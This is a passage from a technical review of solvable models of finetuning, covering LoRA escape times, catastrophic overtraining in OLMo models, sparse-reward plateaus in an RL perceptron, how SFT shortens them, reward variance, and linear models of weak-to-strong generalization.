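Choosing which examples to finetune on can reduce the noise to the same level. If labels are expensive but unlabelled sequences are plentiful, one can label only sequences to which the frozen layer gives nearly uniform scores. The frozen part then varies little between examples and obscures w\* less. This works for Gaussian inputs, but real data may fall into several clusters, and this selection could leave out whole clusters.

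### Good test error with a worse correction

So far, finetuning has used new sequences. If it reuses pretraining sequences with new labels, the best λ depends on the goal. In an example with α_PT = 0.2 and α_FT = 3, the test errors on both tasks were lowest at λ ≈ 0.3, but w had the highest overlap with w\* as λ approached zero, where the layer memorizes its pretraining data. Tuning λ by test error would therefore give a worse estimate of the direction that distinguishes the second task from the first.

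Memorization helps here because both labels of a sequence contain the same noise in this model. A layer that has memorized the first label, including its noise, already accounts for everything in the second label except the contribution of w\*. In the linear version, reuse divides Δ_eff by (1 + 4V/T²)², where V measures how flat the pretraining loss is at its minimum. V grows without limit as the layer approaches a perfect fit, so the effective noise goes to zero. Test error rises because the memorized noise is useless on new sequences and S is a poor estimate of S\*. If the noise in the second label were independent of the noise in the first, memorization would leave an effective noise of Δ instead of zero, and much of the benefit would be lost.

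Which measure matters depends on the use. For a deployed model it is the test error. The overlap matters to someone who wants to study the correction itself or apply it elsewhere. (On the pretraining task, the correction acts as noise, so some forgetting is likely.)

### Why a nearly correct start can be slow

The attention model describes the end of training but not how long training takes. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) studied training time in a simpler network, a single unit trained on each example once. For an input x, the teacher outputs φ(ω\* · x), where ω\* is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions and φ is the activation function. The student outputs φ((μω\* + uω) · x). The frozen part μω\* has the same direction as ω\* but is too short, with μ between 0 and 1. The LoRA correction uω is a number u times a vector ω of length 1. Training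 starts with u close to zero and ω random, so the overlap m = ω · ω\* starts at about 1/√d.

If φ is linear, half the mean squared error is

½[(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)um + u²].

For small learning rates, training follows the gradient of this expression:

du/dt = (1 − μ)m − u

dm/dt = (1 − μ)u(1 − m²).

As in the diagonal network, each factor needs the other in order to grow, and here both u and m start near zero. The term −u makes matters worse, because a correction in a random direction only adds error, so training shrinks it. While u and m are small, m² is negligible, and solutions proportional to exp(rt) must satisfy r² + r − (1 − μ)² = 0. The positive solution is the growth rate

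r = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)) / 2.

This agrees with the paper's result for any activation function, (B + √(B² + 4A²))/2, because the coefficients in the linear case are A = 1 − μ and B = −1. The correction stays small for a time log(d)/(2r), up to an additive constant.

| μ | Starting error (1 − μ)² | Growth rate r | Escape time for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 17 |
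| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 350 |

Near μ = 1 the growth rate is approximately (1 − μ)², so the escape time grows without limit as μ approaches 1, with no jump or kink before that point. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 new examples per step, students with μ = 0.9 stalled for a long time, while those with a small μ soon reached the teacher. The erf and sigmoid activation functions behave like the linear one. For ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the escape is fastest near μ = 0.2 and slows as μ increases further. A higher LoRA rank doesn't help. In a linear network with several units, the escape time near the start is the same for every rank.

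### How much does the delay matter?

In the table, the student with μ = 0.9 is slow only because it starts with an error of 0.01 and has little left to remove. Integrating the equations for d = 1,000 shows that a student with μ = 0 needs about eight time units to reach that error. It then overtakes the student with μ = 0.9, but its lead can never exceed about 0.01. The delay matters only to someone who needs to remove the last percent of error, or whose task has an important part that accounts for a small share of the error.

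The delay also requires LoRA, because LoRA builds the correction as a product of two factors that start near zero. If training could change the whole weight vector, the vector's distance to the target would shrink by the same factor per unit of time at every μ. Since the frozen vector already points in the right direction, the kind of rescaling that Duranthon and colleagues propose would solve this task without any correction.

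Real pretrained weights also contain components that are irrelevant to the second task. Nwemadji and colleagues argue that a random extra component would not change the dynamics. This is not quite right in the linear case, because the correction must also cancel that component. The growth rate then depends only on the distance between the frozen vector and the target. The squared distance is the starting error, so a linear student escapes more slowly when it starts with less error. A network with irrelevant pretrained features would thus escape faster than one with the same μ and no such features.

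The growth rate also depends on the loss function. Under a loss that rewards only the correlation between the output and the label, μ drops out of the gradient and the growth rate is 1 everywhere. But this loss keeps falling as u grows, so training with it can find the direction of the correction but not its size.

### When the correction cannot escape

For some activation functions, A is zero at a particular μ, and the correction does not grow near the start. Nwemadji and colleagues prove that such a value exists for every odd Hermite polynomial of degree three or higher. Hermite polynomials are the standard building blocks for functions of Gaussian inputs. For the cubic z³ − 3z, their formula gives μ ≈ 0.32. Correlation with the labels pulls ω towards the target, while the penalty on the size of the student's output pushes it away, and at this μ these effects cancel. In a simulation at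 μ = 0.325, the overlap was only about 0.04 after 250,000 steps.

Pretraining affects where the student goes after it escapes, which the escape time doesn't measure. For the cubic target, weak pretraining prevents success because only a student with μ above about 0.32 reaches the teacher. Below that value, A is negative, so u and m grow with opposite signs and the correction shortens the frozen vector instead of lengthening it. Gradient descent from a small correction then ends at a local minimum of the average loss, where the student outputs zero for every input.

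The proposed remedy is to train on squared labels first, then switch back to the original labels once the correction points in the right direction. For the cubic at μ = 0.325, the student escaped the first plateau within 20,000 steps. Training switched back to the original labels after about 85,000 steps, and the student recovered the teacher after another long plateau. Squaring removes the values of μ at which training gets stuck for odd Hermite polynomials. For linear, erf and ReLU units, it also keeps the escape time finite as μ approaches 1.

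This works in the linear case because squared labels have zero correlation with any weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear student does best by outputting zero. The correction therefore grows until it cancels the frozen vector, faster for larger μ, and so finds the target's direction. After the switch, only u has to change. Before the switch, however, the error on the original task rises from (1 − μ)² to 1. A developer would have to let the model unlearn the relevant skill before improving it, which is hard to justify when only 1% of the error was left.

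### A guarantee for new directions

These failures need not occur when the second task requires a direction that is absent from the pretrained weights. In *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, Dayi and Chen (2024) studied a two-layer network with k hidden units. Their teacher differs from the pretrained network by a rank-one change that adds the same direction to every unit's weights, with a random sign for each unit. They proved that training on fresh examples recovers this direction to any desired accuracy. If the pretrained units' weight vectors are orthogonal, the number of steps is proportional to d · k⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. The guarantee holds with constant probability over the random starting direction.

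The theorem covers weight changes about as large as the pretrained weights, which are too large to treat the network as linear in its weights. The number of steps grows in proportion to d for a wide family of activation functions. Learning the same teacher from scratch can take far more steps, so pretraining speeds up learning here.

The proof requires the new direction to be orthogonal to every pretrained weight vector, which corresponds to μ = 0 in the single-unit model. It also fixes the size of the correction in advance and trains only one of its two factors, so the two factors never have to grow together from near zero. The theorem and the slowdown are therefore compatible. Typical finetuning probably lies between these two cases, with some directions missing and others present but too weak.

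### Tests in vision transformers

Nwemadji and colleagues also trained small vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. They froze checkpoints saved during pretraining, then trained LoRA corrections and the final classifier on a second task. The table shows accuracy after 100 epochs of finetuning.

| Tasks | Pretraining epochs | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
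|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, then clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Photographs of objects, then house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

The effect was strongest when the second task used the same letters rotated by 25 degrees, with added noise. In all three experiments, the checkpoint that was best at the first task was not the best starting point for the second.

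The link to the solvable model is loose, however. The model predicts that strong pretraining delays the student's learning, whereas these networks seemed to settle at a lower accuracy. They also trained many times on the same 650 to 5,000 examples, while the model's student trains on each example only once. A network that has specialized in letters may have lost features useful for clothing, which would hurt any method that freezes its weights. Repeating the experiment with full finetuning would help separate this explanation from a delay specific to LoRA.

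### Catastrophic overtraining in language models

In a better-known study of language models, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. One of their datasets was Anthropic-HH, which contains conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. After finetuning on it, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, even though it had been the better model before finetuning. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The paper calls this effect catastrophic overtraining. The tests did not measure harmlessness, so the result is evidence only about instruction following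 and general ability.

The drop is small, and all the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from one pretraining run, in which the learning rate fell over time. OLMo-7B showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. To remove the influence of the learning-rate schedule, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did finetuning with a fixed learning rate. As a result, the altered models' performance on web text first improved with more pretraining and then got worse, and the decline began earlier when the change to the weights was larger.

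They derived the same pattern in a linear model that learns features one after another, and a short calculation for a two-layer linear network shows the mechanism. Suppose both layers are d by d matrices, and the network stores a feature of strength s by giving each layer a component of size √s. Learning the feature removes an error of s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, because each layer multiplies the noise in the other. If random noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, the feature increases the expected error by 2γ²ds. Learning the feature therefore reduces the error after noise only if s is greater than 2γ²d. Gradient descent learns strong features first, so continued pretraining eventually adds features that increase the error after noise. In their own linear model, regularizing the finetuning delays this point but somewhat worsens performance on the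 new task.

Nwemadji and colleagues describe their slowdown as consistent with catastrophic overtraining, but the two mechanisms differ. In the single-unit model, the frozen weights stay intact, and any student that escapes in the right direction reaches zero error. In the linear model of Springer and colleagues, finetuning damages what the network learned in pretraining. Most of the language-model evidence concerns this kind of damage, so it does little to confirm the LoRA theory.

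Later work has mostly confirmed the effect but disputed its cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which measured the stability of finetuning rather than its final accuracy, reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo and several BERT models more sensitive to small disturbances during finetuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) finetuned four models with one billion parameters each. At the same finetuning loss, models trained with a higher learning rate had lost more general ability, and their internal activity had rotated further from the original model's. The same happened in a diagonal linear network, where large steps erased pretrained features that the second task did not need and small steps kept them.

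Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so the same change to the weights does more harm. Results from Springer and colleagues' small models count against this explanation but don't refute it. Sensitivity rose with the amount of training even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer runs also had more steps at low learning rates.

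How well a checkpoint can be finetuned depends on how the developer moves from pretraining to finetuning, as well as on the amount of pretraining. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtraining harmed OLMo-1B checkpoints less when the training objective changed gradually from pretraining to instruction following. Mixing a constant share of pretraining data into the finetuning set also helped.

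## When does RL finetuning start to work, and what does supervised finetuning add first?

In the models so far, the student saw the right label for every finetuning example. An RL student sees only a reward for its own answers, so it learns very little until some of those answers are good. Solvable models describe how long this slow phase lasts and how SFT can shorten it. Most use a verifiable reward and don't model human preferences.

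### Learning only from success

The RL perceptron of Patel and colleagues is a student perceptron that makes T decisions in a row, which together form an episode. For each decision it receives a random input x_t and answers y_t = +1 or −1. A teacher perceptron defines the right answers, but the student never sees them. In the basic version, the reward r is 1 if all T answers are right and 0 otherwise. After each episode the weights change by

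w ← w + (η/(T√D)) · r · Σ y_t x_t,

where η is the learning rate and D the number of dimensions. An episode without a reward changes nothing, while a rewarded episode reinforces every answer the student gave. The rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient algorithm.

If the student's weight vector keeps a fixed length of √D, its equations of motion reduce to a single one for the overlap o with the teacher:

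do/dt = (η/√(2π)) · P^(T−1) · (1 − o²) − (η²/(2T)) · P^T · o.

Here P = 1 − arccos(o)/π is the probability that a single decision is right, and one unit of time is D episodes. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher. The second term comes from the noise that random inputs add to every update.

### The sparse-reward plateau

A student with random weights makes each decision correctly with probability P = 0.5. In an episode of T = 12 decisions, it gets all of them right with probability 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. At P = 0.6 the chance is 1 in 459, and at P = 0.8 it is about 7%. Rewards are rare at first, so accuracy hardly changes for a long time. It then rises quickly because each improvement makes the next reward more likely. For small overlaps, the equation gives a plateau whose length is roughly proportional to 2^T/T, so each additional decision nearly doubles it.

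The take-off is a crossover, since the equation has smooth solutions. With time measured in units of D episodes, the plateau before it does not lengthen with the dimension, unlike the plateau of a LoRA correction, because the overlap with the teacher grows, though slowly, even from zero.

The factor P^T applies when every decision is equally hard and independent of the others. Suppose instead that the student has a 95% chance of getting each step right on half of all 12-step problems, and a 50% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 72.5%, and 0.725¹² is about 2%. But the student solves 27% of the problems, nearly all of them easy ones. A language model trained on problems of mixed difficulty may thus improve overall without a plateau, while making no progress on the hardest problems.

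### Penalties can trap the student

One way to shorten the plateau is to penalize failure, so that unrewarded episodes also change the weights. If failed episodes push against the student's answers with learning rate ζ, the equation becomes

do/dt = ((η + ζ)/√(2π)) · P^(T−1) · (1 − o²) − (o/(2T)) · (η²P^T + ζ²(1 − P^T)).

Penalizing failed episodes strengthens the pull towards the teacher, but it also increases the noise. A failed episode doesn't show which decisions were wrong, so the penalty also discourages the right ones. Early in training, when almost every episode fails, this noise can outweigh the pull.

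For T = 13 and η = 1, the equation gives a sharp transition at ζ ≈ 0.25. A student with random initial weights ends at an overlap of about 0.96 (91% correct decisions) just below this value, but only about 0.14 (54% correct) just above it. The good endpoint still exists there, but only a student that starts closer to the teacher reaches it. Patel and colleagues also found that training slows as the penalty approaches the transition from below, which cancels much of the intended speedup. The region with two endpoints shrinks as episodes get shorter, and disappears if T is small enough.

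A safer remedy in the same model is a curriculum that starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves. Another is to reward imperfect episodes.

### Looser rewards start fast and finish slowly

Suppose an episode earns the reward if at least n of its T decisions are right. Patel and colleagues found that a lower n speeds up early learning but leads to a worse student later. They saw the same trade-off in modified versions of the video games Bossfight and Pong. In Bossfight, agents that lost after one hit learned slowly but eventually overtook agents that could survive several.

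Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, derived the size of both effects. The reward carries information about a particular decision only if that decision tips the balance, which happens when exactly n − 1 of the others are right. The probability of this is

C(T−1, n−1) · P^(n−1) · (1 − P)^(T−n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. At P = 0.5, the overlap therefore starts to rise C(T−1, n−1) times as fast as under the all-correct rule. With T = 10, the factor is 9 if nine right decisions are enough and 126 if five are. It falls back to 1 if a single right decision is enough, because then almost every episode earns the reward.

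Later in training, the advantage shifts from the looser rules to the all-correct rule. When the student is right 99% of the time, a given decision in a ten-decision episode determines whether the episode is rewarded in 91% of cases under the all-correct rule, but in only 8% if nine correct decisions are enough. With a constant learning rate and no limit on the length of the weight vector, the error after a long time t is proportional to √(log t/t) under the all-correct rule and to (log t)^(−1/(T−n)) under looser rules that require n correct decisions out of T. Halving the error takes a little over four times as much training under the all-correct rule. Under the nine-out-of-ten rule, it requires squaring the training time, measured in multiples of a fixed reference time. It would make sense to begin with a loose reward and tighten it as the student improves.

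### A model with three stages

The same paper adds pretraining and SFT to the RL perceptron. Inputs have variance 1 in a fraction ρ of directions, called the signal directions, and a smaller variance Δ in the rest. Pretraining fits a linear autoencoder to α_PT · D unlabelled inputs, which amounts to finding the directions of greatest variance in that sample. The encoder then stays frozen, and the student receives only x̃_t, the part of each input that lies in the learned directions. The teacher uses all the signal directions and no others, so the student can never recover what pretraining missed.

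SFT and RL then train the same student in turn. In SFT, each of the T decisions comes with its own label, which is wrong with probability ε. The student changes its weights only where it disagrees with the label:

w ← w + (η/(T√D)) · Σ (label_t · x̃_t), summed over the decisions that differ from their labels.

The RL update is the one above with x̃_t in place of x_t. SFT therefore learns from mistakes, and at P = 0.5 and T = 12 an average episode gives it six decisions to learn from. RL learns from successes, and at the same values it gets only about one reward in thousands of episodes.

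Four order parameters describe the student. J_s and J_n are the signal and noise parts of its inner product with the teacher, and Q_s and Q_n are the corresponding parts of its squared length, all divided by D. With S for the teacher's squared length on the same scale, the accuracy is

P = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin((J_s + J_n)/√(S(Q_s + ΔQ_n))).

The equations for these four numbers do not close. They also depend on other quantities, because the learned directions are slightly tilted relative to the true signal. Patel and colleagues close the equations by replacing each extra quantity with the best-fitting combination of the order parameters they keep. Random matrix theory gives the coefficients exactly, but the equations are still approximate. In simulations with 400 to 1,600 dimensions, the approximation error was small and shrank as the dimension grew, though nobody has shown that it goes to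 zero. The results on how SFT and RL interact therefore belong to the weakest grade of "solved".

### Pretraining and label noise

Two results do not need this approximation. The first is a limit on any student that sees only the learned directions. When α_PT is large, its error cannot fall below

Δ√(1 − ρ) / (π(1 − Δ)√α_PT).

With ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the values in most of the paper's examples, this is about 3.2%/√α_PT, so quadrupling the pretraining data halves it. The square root arises because pretraining misses a share of the teacher's signal proportional to 1/α_PT, and the angle between the student and the teacher is proportional to the square root of that share. Numerically, the final errors of both SFT and RL fall at the same rate but stay above the limit.

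The second result is the endpoint of SFT at a constant learning rate, if the length of the weight vector is free to change. If χ is the share of the variance of the teacher's weighted sum that the student can recover from its inputs, the final error is

arccos((1 − 2ε)χ)/π.

With clean labels, this is √2 times the limit. Wrong labels raise the error far more. If 5% of labels are wrong, the error stays above 14% no matter how good pretraining is. A lower constant learning rate does not help, because it only shortens the weight vector proportionally, which leaves the answers unchanged.

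Whether better pretraining reduces the harm from label noise depends on how the developer sets the learning rate. Patel and colleagues report that it does, and this holds in their calculations with a weight vector of fixed length and a learning rate chosen at every moment to raise accuracy as fast as possible. At a constant learning rate, their formula implies that better pretraining increases the harm. With 5% wrong labels, raising α_PT from 4 to 16 increases the part of the error due to noise from 12.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Better pretraining still lowers the total error in both cases, but at the constant rate it falls only from 14.5% to 14.4%.

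### What SFT adds before RL

SFT has no plateau, so a short period of it can raise the student's accuracy enough to make rewards common. In the model, this removes most of the wait before RL starts to work. With T = 12, raising P from 0.5 to 0.8 makes rewards about 280 times as frequent.

Patel and colleagues also found that longer SFT lowers the error RL finally reaches, with diminishing returns. They calculated this for a weight vector of fixed length and the same locally optimal learning rate. These conditions probably matter, because the learning rate drops to almost zero once the next RL step would no longer raise accuracy, and where this happens can depend on where the student started. Unless the equations have several stable endpoints, RL with a constant learning rate would reach the same endpoint from any start, so SFT would save time without improving the final result.

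The advantage of SFT comes from feedback on each step rather than from supervision itself. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* for a one-layer transformer that solves a problem in several steps, each using the result of the previous one. One such problem is parity, or determining whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even. If the reward scores every step, RL learns the whole chain in a single update. SFT does too if each step starts from the correct result of the previous one. But if each step starts from the model's own earlier output, later steps get useful feedback only once the earlier ones are right, so the model learns them one at a time. A reward for the final answer alone carries almost no information about parity.

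### Dividing the compute

Patel and colleagues searched for the split of compute between pretraining, SFT and RL that gives the highest final accuracy. Pretraining received the largest share at every budget they examined. When labels were noisier, the best split gave less compute to SFT and more to RL. As the total budget grew, RL's share first rose and then fell. With 30% wrong labels, pretraining plus SFT beat pretraining plus RL at small budgets but did worse at larger ones.

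Using all three stages was best throughout, but it could not have done worse than using fewer, because the search could set the share for SFT or RL to zero. The exact shares depend on how much compute each stage is assumed to need. With 1,000 passes over the pretraining data and T = 6, raising α_PT by 1 takes as much compute as about 830 time units of finetuning, and an SFT episode takes as much as an RL episode. For language models, RL usually takes more because the model must generate its own answers. The calculation also leaves out the cost of obtaining labels. It favours RL by assuming that the reward is always correct while the labels are not.

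### Skills that RL does not use

In a variant of the model, the student has eight separate skills, each a perceptron with its own teacher, and a set of weights that combines them. RL trains both the skills and the combination on a task that needs only some of the skills. Those skills improve, while the others get slightly worse and then stop changing. This happens because, in the equations, the update to each skill is proportional to its weight in the combination, and RL shifts weight towards the skills the task needs.

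The result suggests that abilities irrelevant to the reward can survive RL, but the model's design makes this easy. Each skill has its own weights and inputs, so improving one cannot overwrite another the way it can in a network whose tasks share weights.

### A test on a language model

Patel and colleagues tested the plateau on OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They trained it with 20 to 300 steps of SFT on 747 worked solutions, then 1,000 steps of RL with GRPO on the remaining training problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. Without SFT, the reward stayed near zero at first. After SFT, it rose faster over three random seeds. Before SFT, the model could often write coherent solutions in the right format, so SFT probably did more than teach the format.

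The experiment is consistent with the model, but also with almost any theory in which SFT makes early success more likely. A more specific test would vary the number of steps a problem requires and check whether the plateau lengthens as P^T implies. The longest SFT run covered its 747 examples only about three times, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effects of much longer SFT.

### When more SFT makes RL worse

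Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined that case in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, then applied the same RL to both versions. The table shows averages over eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Starting point for RL | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
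| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model with more SFT scored higher before RL but lower after it. In the last row, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the base model and reset a small number of neurons to their original values. This nearly halved its score before RL but gave it the highest score afterward. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained to use tools in customer service. After RL, the version with less SFT scored 78.3 on retail tasks, compared with 70.3 for the version with more, but 16.1 compared with 19.9 on airline tasks. Patel and colleagues themselves cite two other studies from 2026 in which higher accuracy after SFT did not always lead to better results after RL.

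In the three-stage model, a longer warm start never did harm. The conflict probably arises because the model's student receives new examples at every step and so cannot memorize them. EvoLM-4B was trained on the same solutions 32 times, and its training loss fell to 0.002. Its next-token predictions also became nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. The perceptron cannot change in this way, because it always gives exactly one answer to an input and its variety comes from the random inputs. A language model with such low entropy rarely samples the alternatives that RL would need to reward.

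The warm-start calculations also leave out a possible loss of adaptability, because they assume that the perceptron's weight vector has a fixed length and that the learning rate is readjusted at every moment. Otherwise, a longer weight vector turns less with each update. Similarly, SFT for 32 passes left EvoLM-4B with larger weights, and RL then changed them less. The perceptron model therefore supports a modest amount of SFT on varied data, enough to make rewards common, but it doesn't show that developers should train until the SFT score stops rising.

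### Accurate rewards can still teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RL is slow when the reward variance is low, meaning that the answers the model is likely to write for a given prompt get similar rewards. This is true however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. Rare success is one case of low reward variance.

The reason is easiest to see if each answer y has its own adjustable score θ_y, and the model's probabilities π(y) are the softmax of these scores. Write r̄ for the average reward. Then

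∂r̄/∂θ_y = π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), the squared length of the gradient is at most the sum of π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)², which is the reward variance. If the model's likely answers all earn nearly the same reward, the objective is nearly flat. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Lowering the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The proof covers training with exact gradients and very small steps.

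A reward of 0 or 1 with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). For the perceptron under the all-correct rule with T = 12, the variance across episodes is 0.0002 at P = 0.5 and 0.064 at P = 0.8. Moderate SFT can therefore help by moving the model to a point where some attempts succeed and others fail. Too much SFT can lower the variance again by making all attempts alike. But this cannot fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues, who measured larger gradients during RL after 32 passes of SFT than after two, even though the weights moved less.

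Learned preference rewards can also have low variance, so this result is more directly relevant to alignment training than the perceptron models are. A reward model that gives three answers scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues tested this by finetuning the language model Pythia-2.8B on several proxy rewards, all put on the same scale. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement to define the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It raised the true reward much more slowly than proxies that ranked 59% to 66% of the model's own answer pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With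 longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

High variance is also not enough without accuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, since the variance depends on which answers a model tends to write. A developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark may therefore pick one that trains their model slowly. They could detect this before RL by using the reward model to score a sample of their model's answers.

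## When can a finetuned model surpass the flawed supervisor it learns from?

In the supervised models so far, the teacher provided the labels, with at most random noise added. Human labelers also make systematic mistakes, which do not average out with more examples. A student that fits such labels perfectly repeats the mistakes. In practice, though, students often end up better than the source of their labels, and solvable models help explain why.

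### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this a question for alignment research. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise behaviour that they cannot fully evaluate. To study the problem in advance, the OpenAI team let a weak language model stand in for the people. They finetuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much stronger pretrained model on those labels alone. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

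(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when finetuned on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

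Papers on this subject often call the weak model the teacher. Since its answers are partly wrong, "supervisor" is the clearer name.

### A student that corrects the supervisor's regularization

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found three ways a student can outperform its supervisor. The simplest doesn't require the two to differ in ability. Both are linear models trained by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on new inputs.

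Let the teacher's weight vector have length 1, let Q be the squared length of the supervisor's vector, and let R be its inner product with the teacher's. Leaving out unavoidable noise, the supervisor's error is 1 − 2R + Q. The student's penalty shrinks the supervisor's weights, by a share a on average, with an average squared share b. In these terms, the formula that Moniri and Hassani proved for the high-dimensional limit becomes

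student error − supervisor error = bR − (2a − b)(Q − R).

If the student has c dimensions per input, then

a = [√((1 + c + λ)² − 4c) − 1 + c − λ] / (2c) and b = a − λ · da/dλ.

With unlimited inputs, a is simply λ/(1 + λ) and b is its square.

Since b is never larger than a, the student can beat the supervisor only if Q > R, which means the supervisor's weights are too large for how well they align with the target. For a ridge supervisor, this happens exactly when its penalty was too weak. If the penalty was right or too strong, no student of this kind can beat the supervisor, because further shrinking only removes signal.

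With 500 dimensions, 2,000 labelled examples and label noise of variance 1, a supervisor trained without a penalty has R = 1 and Q = 4/3.

| Model | Penalty strength | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0 | 0.333 |
| Student, 2,000 inputs | 0.24 | 0.263 |
| Student, unlimited inputs | 0.33 | 0.250 |
| Supervisor, best penalty | 0.25 | 0.236 |

The student removes up to a quarter of the supervisor's error by correcting for the supervisor's poor training, but a properly trained supervisor would have done better than the student.

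It also requires enough inputs. With fewer inputs than dimensions, some of the supervisor's signal never reaches the student. The formula then implies that a student can beat an unpenalized supervisor only if the supervisor's error exceeds

1 / (4c − 1 − 4√(c² − c)).

This is 1/3 at c = 1 and rises towards 1 as inputs get scarcer, so the gain in the example shrinks to zero as the number of inputs falls to 500. Moniri and Hassani add that the result depends only on the means and covariances of the inputs, so the inputs need not be Gaussian.

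### Better features, or a skill the supervisor lacks

The second mechanism gives the student a real advantage. Its penalty spares one direction, which has an overlap of ζ with the teacher's weights. As in linear probing, such a penalty arises when pretraining has already learned that direction. The student's error falls by a further

ζ²R · [2a(1 − R) + bR].

This term is never negative, so the student can now beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. For the supervisor in the last row of the table and a student with unlimited inputs, the lowest error is 0.233 at ζ = 0.5, 0.202 at 0.8, 0.089 at 0.98 and 0.056 at 1. Some error remains even at a perfect overlap because the supervisor's penalty made the signal too small, and the student copies its size. The improvement has no threshold in ζ, but a mediocre overlap reduces the error very little.

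For the third mechanism, Moniri and Hassani use two-layer nonlinear networks. The correct answer is the sum of two functions, σ_e(β_e · x) + σ_h(β_h · x), where the directions β_e and β_h are orthogonal. The easy function σ_e has a linear component, which the hard function σ_h lacks. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both vocabulary (easy to learn but specific to the task) and reasoning (hard to learn but useful across tasks).

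The first gradient step moves a network's weights mainly along the average of label times input. That average points along the easy direction, β_e, because the part of the target that depends on the hard direction, β_h, has no linear component and contributes nothing to it. A supervisor that starts from random weights therefore learns β_e and misses β_h. The student's pretrained weights already contain β_h. Moniri and Hassani proved that one step on the supervisor's labels adds β_e without removing β_h, so the student has both. The theorem covers only the weights after a single step, not the student's error. Moniri and Hassani also caution that excessive training on the supervisor's labels can make the student lose β_h.

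### Why it helps to stop early

The danger of long training already exists in a linear model. Write s for the difference between the student's starting weights and the teacher's, and e for the difference between the supervisor's weights and the teacher's. With plenty of inputs of equal variance in every direction, training without a penalty moves the student in a straight line towards the supervisor. If s and e are orthogonal, as independent errors nearly are in high dimensions, the student's error after a share t of the way is

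(1 − t)²|s|² + t²|e|².

The student's error reaches a minimum of |s|²|e|²/(|s|² + |e|²), which is below both its starting error and the supervisor's error. The student is closest to the target partway through training, much as the average of two independent estimates is more accurate than either one. A student that starts from zero and learns from the supervisor with error 0.333 reaches an error of 0.25, the same as with the ridge penalty. One that starts with an error of 0.1 reaches 0.077. Both errors rise to 0.333 if training continues.

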